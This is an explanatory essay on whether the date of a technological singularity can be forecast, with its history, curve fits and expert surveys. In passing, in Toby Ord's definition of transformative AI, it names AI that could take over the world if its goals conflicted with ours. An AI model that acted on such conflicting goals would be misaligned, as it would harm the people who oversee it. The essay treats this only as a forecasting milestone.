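# Can the Date of a Technological Singularity Be Forecast, and Has It Already Begun?

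## What the singularity is and what forecasting its date would require

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by machine intelligence, advances so fast that nobody living before it can foresee what life after it will be like. Forecasts of its date differ by decades. One of the people who shaped the idea expected it before 2001, others expect it in the 2030s or 2040s, some doubt that it will ever come, and some hold that it has already begun. The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving, but a good part of the difference arises because people use the word "singularity" for different events.

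### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, illustrates it with the function y = 1/x. As x shrinks toward zero, y grows without limit, and when x is zero, y has no value. Astrophysicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the term to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend, a pioneer of computing. Ulam recalled an undated conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be bringing humanity close to an "essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and it gives no year or cause for the singularity and does not mention thinking machines.

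Other people tied the idea to machines. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines which had begun to think would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined how machines could speed up science. Engineers would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then build one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They would teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and science would develop explosively from there.

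Good set out the standard form of the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

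In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good at length and turned the idea into a forecast. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity; without it, he thought, accelerating progress would bring only a glut of technology. He saw several routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and improvements to the human brain. A critic had complained that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

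Kurzweil instead defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he expects people to merge with their machines during it. He forecasts it for 2045 based on growth curves for computing, and he still held to that forecast in September 2026, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report. Because he defines it as a period, it can begin before it culminates. He wrote in his 2005 book that the transition was already in its early stages, so the claim that the singularity has begun is at least that old.

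### Three meanings and what each would date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, tried to sort out the resulting confusion in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which supported his work. He found three schools of thought:

- Accelerating change, which he associates with Kurzweil. Technology feeds on itself, and in the strong version it follows curves smooth enough for people to predict when it will cross a given threshold.
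- The intelligence explosion, which is Good's idea. Once technology improves the minds that make technology, each improvement helps to bring about the next.
- The event horizon, which he takes from Vinge. People cannot foresee what minds cleverer than theirs will do, much as nobody can name the next move of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing at its level.

The three meanings support each other in their mild versions but conflict in their strong ones. Someone who extends today's computing trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 is assuming that an intelligence explosion will not change the trend and that the world after that point can be predicted. Yudkowsky's classification is a little too neat for Vinge, whose essay contains all three ideas: a date based on hardware trends, a runaway increase in intelligence, and a limit on what we can foresee. It is still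 the right place to start, because attempts to date the singularity differ greatly depending on which meaning is used.

An intelligence explosion has a threshold. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *r* further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then yields a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, only physical limits bound the total. A forecaster can try to estimate when *r* will reach 1, but the sum leaves out calendar time, and a round of improvement might take a day or several years. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops by their delays. AI that improves software has the shortest delays, because each step only requires training a new model. AI that improves chip technology comes next,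 and AI that expands chip production has the longest delays, because it requires building factories.

Accelerating change has no threshold of this kind. An exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year, so no year on it stands out as the singularity, and the forecaster has to choose which level counts. Kurzweil grants that growth rates stay finite and that the break appears only to unenhanced humans. The event horizon depends even more on the observer. Vinge thought that science fiction writers had already run into an "opaque wall" by 1993, and he expected people in other creative fields to meet it later.

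### The milestones that forecasters use instead

Because the singularity is hard to define precisely, most careful forecasts date some milestone on the way to it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most mental work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, might last days or many years. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

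These events could happen many years apart. A company could have AGI for years before the economy changed much, if the system cost too much to run or if laws and habits kept it out of most workplaces. AI that still failed at many human tasks could transform the economy by being cheap and excellent at the rest. And if takeoff is slow, a correct date for AGI could be decades too early for superintelligence.

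Even a single milestone takes many details to define. In a 2016 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser tried to define "high-level machine intelligence" precisely, starting from the idea of AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Under his definition, the AI must match the median paid worker in each of 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, with up to six months of training per job and at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. At that price it would replace almost nobody at first. Muehlhauser noted that somebody who cares mainly about employment might instead ask when AI will do 70% of occupations at human cost. For those who fear losing control of AI, the relevant milestone might be matching the 90th-percentile worker, at any price, in a handful of skills such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, which could easily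 happen before either of the others. He found that published forecasts rarely defined their target this closely, which makes it hard to tell whether two forecasters who give different dates actually disagree.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), is more relaxed about vague terms. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers cannot name the step at which they entered it, but they could sensibly plan for it from the valley. The term loses its usefulness as AGI gets close, and Ord thought this was already starting to happen. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 had argued that the best AI of the day counted as AGI, and Ord, though he would set the bar somewhat higher, agreed that the question was debatable. He prefers to date transformative AI, by which he loosely means AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is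 doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

### Timelines as distributions

A timeline, in this field, is a probability distribution over the date of a stated milestone. Ord reproduces one from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Divided by US presidential terms, Kokotajlo's probabilities were:

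| When the milestone arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% | 28% |
| Next term | 35% | 63% |
| The term after that | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | 100% |

The median is the date at which the running total reaches 50%, which for Kokotajlo was 2030. The 80% interval runs from the date at which the total reaches 10% to the date at which it reaches 90%, here from 2027 to some year after 2050. The most likely year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. A newspaper could accurately report 2028, 2030 or "perhaps after 2050" from this one distribution. The long right tail is typical, since delays can add decades but the milestone can't arrive earlier than the present.

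The same forecaster gives different median dates for different milestones. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is AI that a leading AI company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. The group plans to revise its forecasts every quarter, so the mid-2028 median is current only as of early 2026.

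Only some older forecasts fit this form. Good's "more probable than not" within the twentieth century implies a median date before 2001. Vinge's "surprised" can't be converted in the same way, because he attached no probability to it, and the word could describe a 70% interval or a 95% interval. A distribution can also assign some probability to the event never happening, a possibility Vinge took seriously. If that probability exceeds one half, the distribution has no median date.

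A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. About four in five of the things they call 80% likely happen, and about one in five outcomes falls outside their 80% intervals. Nobody can check calibration on a single event. Superintelligence arriving in 2030 would not prove Kokotajlo's distribution right, nor would arrival in 2060 refute it, since the distribution allowed for that date. Evidence of calibration has to come from a forecaster's record on many smaller questions.

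### Three tests of a meaningful forecast

Anyone can write down a distribution, so whether one deserves attention depends on three further things, which apply equally to growth curves, surveys and models.

A definition passes the recognition test if people could tell that the event had happened. Muehlhauser's definition passes, at least in principle, because a committee could go through the list of occupations. Ulam's "essential singularity" fails. AGI is somewhere in between, and its vagueness matters more the shorter the forecast. Three years of doubt about when AGI arrived hardly affects a forecast that spans fifty years, but it can make a forecast of "within two years" impossible to check.

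To pass the baseline test, the method behind the date must have done better than a simple rule that requires no insight. For AI, the obvious rule is to predict the same number of years away every time. From a chart of published predictions, Muehlhauser estimated by eye that the median forecast had been slipping by about one year per calendar year and had always stayed ten to fifty years away. The economist John Quiggin (2026) jokes about this pattern in *The Singularity has been postponed*, saying that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. Forecasts of the singularity itself cannot yet be scored, so a method has to be tested on nearer targets, such as next year's results on a set of tasks, where the rules to beat are "the trend continues" or "nothing changes". Success on those targets is evidence for the method, but the evidence weakens as the forecast reaches further ahead.

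A range is narrow enough to pass the decision test if somebody would act differently with it than without it. Muehlhauser's 70% interval in 2016 ran from 10 to 120 years, and Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. Ranges this wide are useless for choosing the year in which to do something, but they can pass the test for other decisions. Ord puts only about a one-in-five chance on transformative AI within five years, which is roughly how long a book takes to be written and have an effect, and he concludes that writing one can still be worthwhile.

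### Can the unforeseeable have a foreseeable date?

One could object that if the singularity is by definition the point beyond which nobody can foresee events, then nobody can forecast its date.

Being unable to predict what follows a singularity does not rule out forecasting its date. The things that would bring superhuman AI closer (computing power, better algorithms, money and research effort) can all be measured before it arrives. Vinge described the singularity as a wall across the future and still gave a range of years for reaching it.

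Vinge did not mean the wall quite literally, either. The economist Robin Hanson organised a critical discussion of the essay in 1998 and pressed him on the word "unknowable". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, reported being mostly satisfied that Vinge meant something weaker, that life after the singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable". Kurzweil likewise finds it difficult but not impossible to look past the event horizon.

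Part of the objection still holds. If AI systems do more and more of the research in the final stretch before the singularity, the pace of progress will depend on systems that forecasters understand less and less, which makes that period harder to predict too. Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers involved. Forecasters therefore have reason to trust a date for the start of takeoff more than a date for its end, and to widen the interval for anything after AI takes over AI research.

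Another objection is that the question is moot even if a date may be foreseeable. The singularity may have already happened or be under way, which would leave no start date to forecast. Or a date, however accurate, might not change what anyone should do.

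## Whether a date can be read off historical growth curves

The oldest way to date the singularity is to plot some measure of progress against time, fit a formula to the data, and extend the curve. The method appeals largely because it requires no theory of intelligence. But the predicted date depends heavily on the kind of formula the forecaster picks, and several kinds often fit the same data about equally well.

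### Exponential growth

An exponentially growing quantity doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every two years, half the height of its chart comes from the last two years, so the line looks nearly flat for most of its length and rises steeply at the right-hand edge. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart in 1800, and it would have put the explosion in 1800. The essay reproduces drawings by Philip Winston that extend a single exponential curve ten years at a time. In each new drawing, the stretch that used to look vertical becomes part of the flat section, and a new vertical stretch appears at the edge.

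Kelly had a similar complaint about one of Kurzweil's charts, which shows the shrinking gaps between major events in the history of life and technology. Its axes are logarithmic and count time backwards from the present. The events fall along a straight line, but a line on such a chart always ends at the present, no matter when someone draws it. The chart left out the most recent thirty years. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line across them, the singularity appeared to be due immediately.

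Kelly is right that nobody can read a date from the bend in an exponential curve. Kurzweil replied in 2006 that he meant an event horizon, not a point where anything becomes infinite. His date is then the year in which an exponential curve crosses a chosen level, and such dates are fairly robust to errors in the level. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a forecaster who sets the level a thousand times too low is wrong by only about ten years, because a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. But a curve of computing power doesn't show that machines overtake people at that level, or at any level, so that claim needs separate evidence.

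### Hyperbolic growth

Some curves do single out a date. In hyperbolic growth the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite time. The usual equation is

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a)

where x is the quantity, k is a constant, and the exponent a measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Dividing by x gives the growth rate, g = k·x^a. If a is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If a is 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate.

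To find the date, divide both sides by x^(1+a) and integrate from today, when x = x₀, to a time t years ahead:

x₀^(−a) − x^(−a) = a·k·t

As x goes to infinity, x^(−a) goes to zero, which leaves t = x₀^(−a)/(a·k). Today's growth rate is g = k·x₀^a, so the wait is simply

T = 1/(a·g)

For something that now grows by 3% a year, the formula gives:

| Exponent a | Time to first doubling | Each later doubling takes | Infinity after |
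|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 years | 50% as long as the one before | 33 years |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 71% as long | 67 years |
| 0.1 | 22 years | 93% as long | 333 years |
| 0 | 23 years | the same time | never |

The wait ranges from 33 years to forever, but the first doubling takes 17 to 23 years in every row. Ordinary fluctuations would make it hard to distinguish some of these rows using only the next two decades of data.

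Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, applied the same equation to AI research. In their version, x is the quality of AI software, and AI systems do all the research that improves it. If the exponent is 0.39 and x starts growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, x reaches infinity after 16.65 months.

They rightly offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. The exponent depends on how quickly AI research runs into diminishing returns, and one estimate they cite implies a 90% interval of roughly −0.3 to 1.1. At zero or below there is no explosion. When they turned that interval into a probability distribution, the exponent had a 74% chance of being positive. Given a positive exponent, the median wait was about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The mean wait was infinite, because the estimate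 cannot exclude exponents very close to zero, which produce enormously long waits, so a forecaster using this kind of model has to quote the median instead.

Watching the process would not quickly reveal the exponent either. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to tell steady growth from accelerating growth. They assumed an easy case, in which the observer already knows the starting pace and the size of the possible acceleration. For an exponent of 0.39 and improvements that each double the software's quality, their formula gives about eight doublings at a 5% error rate. By then, nearly nine-tenths of the expected time to the singularity would have passed.

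In the same paper, Li and colleagues prove for a version of their model that if each improvement takes a fixed time to feed back into research, however short, the quantity stays finite at every date. Toby Ord makes the general point in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one trip round the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. But with a three-month delay and otherwise similar numbers, the logarithm of the software's quality would still double about every six months, which is far faster than exponential growth. Because the delay removes the date at which the quantity becomes infinite, the forecaster must again choose what level to count as the singularity.

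### Friday 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbolic forecast appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people, t is the calendar year, and a, in the notation above, is about 1. When t reaches 2026.87, the denominator is zero and the formula gives an infinite population. That decimal falls in mid-November, and they named Friday the 13th, evidently as a joke, since their margin of error was five and a half years either way.

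Most animal populations level off as crowding makes food and space scarce. Von Foerster and his colleagues chose a hyperbola because they supposed that people, who can communicate and cooperate, would support themselves better as their numbers rose, and that the population would therefore grow faster. The curve fit two thousand years of population data closely, with a typical error of about 7%. People in different centuries would also have found roughly the same date, so it was not the kind of mirage that Kelly later described. The group calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

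The day has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Under the formula, the rate would have kept rising, to about 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, but the actual population was about 7.8 billion.

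The failure took decades to show in the population count, because growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required and put the count ahead. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. According to Willms's abstract for a mathematics talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the count was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted day. By then the growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century. Checking a hyperbolic extrapolation therefore requires looking at the growth rate, because the level can look right long after the process behind it has stopped.

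That process was a loop in which more people produced more ideas, better technology fed more people, and those people had more ideas. The loop broke when richer societies began to have fewer children, so that better technology no longer led to more people. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that AI might repair the loop, since money could then buy researchers without anyone having to raise them. If so, the failure of the hyperbolic trend around 1960 doesn't rule out a later one. But a forecaster would have to show that the new loop has closed, and two thousand years of population figures can't show that.

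### Twelve thousand years of world output

Population may have been the wrong thing to measure. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, thought economic output was a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he fitted a model related to the 1960 equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people living on $400 each, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. For most of that span, the numbers are rough population estimates multiplied by an income near subsistence.

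Roodman added to the equation a term for steady decay or appreciation and a random shock at every instant, so that a plague or an early invention changes all of later history. He then searched for the parameter values that make the recorded figures most probable, and used them to simulate 10,000 alternative histories. He estimated the exponent at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Real output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Starting from the 2019 level, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

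The model's chance of no explosion ever is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. No sensible person is that sure of anything about the economy, and Roodman does not claim to be. The figure, like the 16-year range, takes the form of the equation as given. Changing the data moves the date a good deal further than the range suggests:

| Data | Median explosion year |
|---|---|
| Preferred series: output since 10,000 BCE, roughly one figure per decade after 1950 | 2047 |
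| The same, extended back to 1 million BCE | 2041 |
| Extended back to 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's output estimates, stopped in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | 2175 |

Adding nineteen more years of data moved the forecast from 2031 to 2047, so the date receded almost as fast as time passed. This happened because growth was slower than the formula T = 1/(a·g) requires. If a is 0.55 and the wait from 2019 is 28 years, growth in 2019 should have been more than 6% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7% a year. Putting that rate into the formula, and ignoring the random shocks, gives a date near 2068.

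Roodman reports such failures himself. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model would have predicted from earlier data, with three figures in a row above the 90th percentile of its predictions, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than it would have predicted. He also argues that output cannot become infinite because innovations take time to spread, energy and natural resources are limited, and people change their behaviour. When he added a natural resource that economic activity uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the long-run growth process is unstable, and that if the old pattern resumes, AI is the most plausible cause.

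In a forum discussion of *Modeling the human trajectory*, a commenter objected that the result involves little discovery, because anyone who assumes that growth depends on innovation, and innovation on population size, can derive the explosion in a few lines. This is partly fair, though Roodman's procedure could have returned an exponent of zero and did not. The assumption also has roots in the standard economic growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s. In that model, doubling the workers and machines doubles output. If technology doubles too, output quadruples, leaving four times as much to reinvest. Solow avoided an explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does, so his model assumes steady growth just as Roodman's assumes acceleration.

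I would be wrong to treat the two as equally good guides to the next few decades, however.

Roodman points out that income per person in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from much earlier, when the figures are roughest. The long record is decent evidence that growth can speed up again, but it is little help in predicting when.

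### Growth in eras

On Roodman's curve the agricultural and industrial revolutions are ripples on one long acceleration. Robin Hanson treats them as the main events. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, divided two million years of world output into eras, each with its own constant doubling time:

| Era | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
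| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

The actual economy of the time doubled about every 15 years, which Hanson explained by placing it in the middle of a slow transition from farming to industry. His three exponentials fit the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors the exponentials because they have more adjustable parameters.

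Exponential growth within an era doesn't show when the era will end, so Hanson estimated the date of the next one by comparing eras. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as the earlier growth of animal brains, the date is 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Estimates of the next era's doubling time vary less, from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, but they assume that the growth rate will increase by about as much as it did in previous transitions.

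Hanson tested the approach by refitting it to data that stopped in 1900. The doubling time for industry barely changed, but the date at which industry would come to dominate moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that the method is worse at predicting timing than growth rates. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he suggested that a new era might come within about 50 years, with an economic doubling time between one month and four years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he gave "within a century or so" and a doubling time of a month or less.

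With so few past transitions, none of these dates deserves much weight. The model is more useful for what it implies about warning time. In an example from Hanson, the new era first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value, for example from 4% to 4.24%. The year before, the effect is below 0.4%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If transitions work this way, a small sector already growing at the pace of the next era would be a better early sign than total output, although Hanson notes that nearly all fast-growing sectors slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them.

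### Curves fitted to AI

AI seems to be such a sector, and people have begun to fit hyperbolas to it directly. In February 2026 the blogger Cam Pedersen did so, half in jest, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, using five series: scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test; the amount of AI text a dollar buys; the intervals between major model releases; the share of code that AI writes; and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The resulting date for the singularity is a Tuesday in 2034.

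The date depends entirely on the count of papers, the only one of the five series that curves towards a finite date. Without it, the best-fitting date moves to the edge of whatever range the computer searches, while removing any of the other four changes nothing. Pedersen later corrected three wrong test scores and got the same date to the millisecond, because the scores had never influenced it. Pedersen acknowledges in the post that the fit measures researchers' excitement about AI rather than the abilities of the machines.

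A more serious attempt used a better series. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2025 a forum user called Valentin2026 argued in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* that these task lengths were heading for infinity. The formula was H = C/(T − t)^q, where H is the task length, T is the date of the singularity and q is the reciprocal of the exponent a. The date depended on q:

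| q | Equivalent a | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 11 December 2027 |

The data did little to narrow the choice of q, since the fit kept improving until q reached 40. Valentin2026 capped q at 3 on other grounds, partly by analogy with physics. The dates produced by values of q up to 3 have all passed, and AI systems still cannot complete tasks of unlimited length.

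The comparison with exponential growth also contained a mistake, which another user, gjm, found and Valentin2026 acknowledged. The hyperbola had been fitted to the task lengths and the exponential to their logarithms, which made the exponential look worse for the latest and longest tasks. In *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than*, gjm fitted both in the same way, and the exponential had about half the error of the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential did about as well as a double exponential, which implies much faster growth in future, and an S-curve, which implies that growth will level off.

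*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models AI as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each wave of technology, and fits them to historical statistics on AI and to counts of AI papers. In this model, the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and will decline around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts another, so the paper concludes that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. But an S-curve has a ceiling by definition, so adding a few of them together cannot produce a singularity, just as a hyperbola always produces one. The ceiling is also very hard to estimate before growth has clearly slowed.

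Every real trend levels off eventually, but it is hard to know when. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, offers a rule for people who know nothing about the mechanism: expect the wait ahead to be about as long as the time already passed. Someone who passes a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago should expect the next eruption in about ten minutes, but should expect a far longer wait if it has been quiet for 100,000 years. By the same rule, a trend that has lasted ten years has an even chance of lasting at least ten more and a one-in-four chance of lasting at least thirty more.

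That is a reasonable default, but knowing the mechanism can easily overturn it. By 1960, the population trend had lasted nearly two thousand years, so the rule would have put the chance of a break within eight years at less than half a percent, but the growth rate peaked in 1968. Evidence about why families were choosing to have fewer children would have helped von Foerster more than any number of additional population counts.

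## Surveys of experts, forecasting panels and financial markets

A fitted curve leaves out much of what people know about AI, such as which problems researchers are stuck on and where the money is going. Another way to get a date is to collect the judgement of AI researchers, forecasters with good records, and investors, who might know these things. They also date milestones rather than the singularity itself, with medians ranging from 2027 to 2116. Much of that spread comes from the wording of the questions.

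### What AI researchers expected in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It had not yet published the 2024 results when it released its *FAQ* on the survey's methods in October 2025. The 2023 survey is now mainly a record of what AI researchers thought a year after ChatGPT came out.

For that wave, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. They had 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They offered each respondent $50 regardless of their answers, which encouraged people to take part but not to be accurate. They kept the invitation vague about the topic to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. AI Impacts found one bias that probably made the forecast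 date slightly later than a fully representative sample would have given. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than others and expected human-level AI sooner.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents one of two questions about human-level AI. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

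| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These dates are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

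Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came at the end of a series about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, after respondents had also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make automation seem further away than the phrase "every task" does. Some respondents may also have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions. Whatever the explanation, most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from the question they were asked.

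Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for occupations). For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 in the second's. The published figure of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight and lies between their dates of about 2040 and 2057.

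The contradiction is clearer in the raw answers. The reanalysis *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent asked to name a year gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for the probability of its arrival within 20 years said 30%. Nobody knows which framing produces better forecasts.

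The dates also depend on how the analyst combines the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski used the median person's probability and combined the task and occupation questions, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is a better choice than the average, but it moves the dates a lot because the respondents disagreed so widely. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. For full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100, many answers were close to zero and many close to 100%. A pooled figure of 50% then reflects disagreement between two fairly confident groups rather than uncertainty shared across the field.

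A less direct estimate gives some reason to prefer the task date. In the journal version of the paper, published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they started in it, and extended that pace forward. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for all tasks and far from the 93 they gave for all occupations. The estimate ignores any acceleration, though most respondents thought progress in their area had sped up.

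The 2047 estimate is for high-level machine intelligence, not the singularity. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of such intelligence existing, and an 80% chance within thirty years. For AI vastly better than people at all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%. These answers have hardly changed since 2016. Researchers as a group took an intelligence explosion seriously, but they expected superintelligence to come years or decades after human-level AI.

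### The 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has put similar questions to people chosen partly for their skill at forecasting. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants who were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then argued about them in teams. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's geopolitical forecasting contest. Those results show skill, but on questions with much shorter horizons.

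The organisers could pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. They couldn't do this for questions about 2100, such as the chance of AGI by then, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster also predicted the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters, and earned more the closer the prediction came. Forecasters who can't talk to the other group, but expect it to look hard for the best-supported answer, do best by looking for that answer too.

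The method encourages effort, but it can't reward forecasters for being right when everyone else is wrong. A forecaster with a good argument that the other group has not heard scores better by ignoring it when making a prediction, and a mistake that both groups share doesn't lower anyone's score.

The tournament's AGI question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The median superforecaster put the chance at 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The AI experts gave higher probabilities. All of these forecasts came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

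In 2025 the institute began regular surveys of a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
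- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. These dates assume that the event happens this century, which the median member of each group gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by that 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their median without the assumption falls in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may belong to different people.

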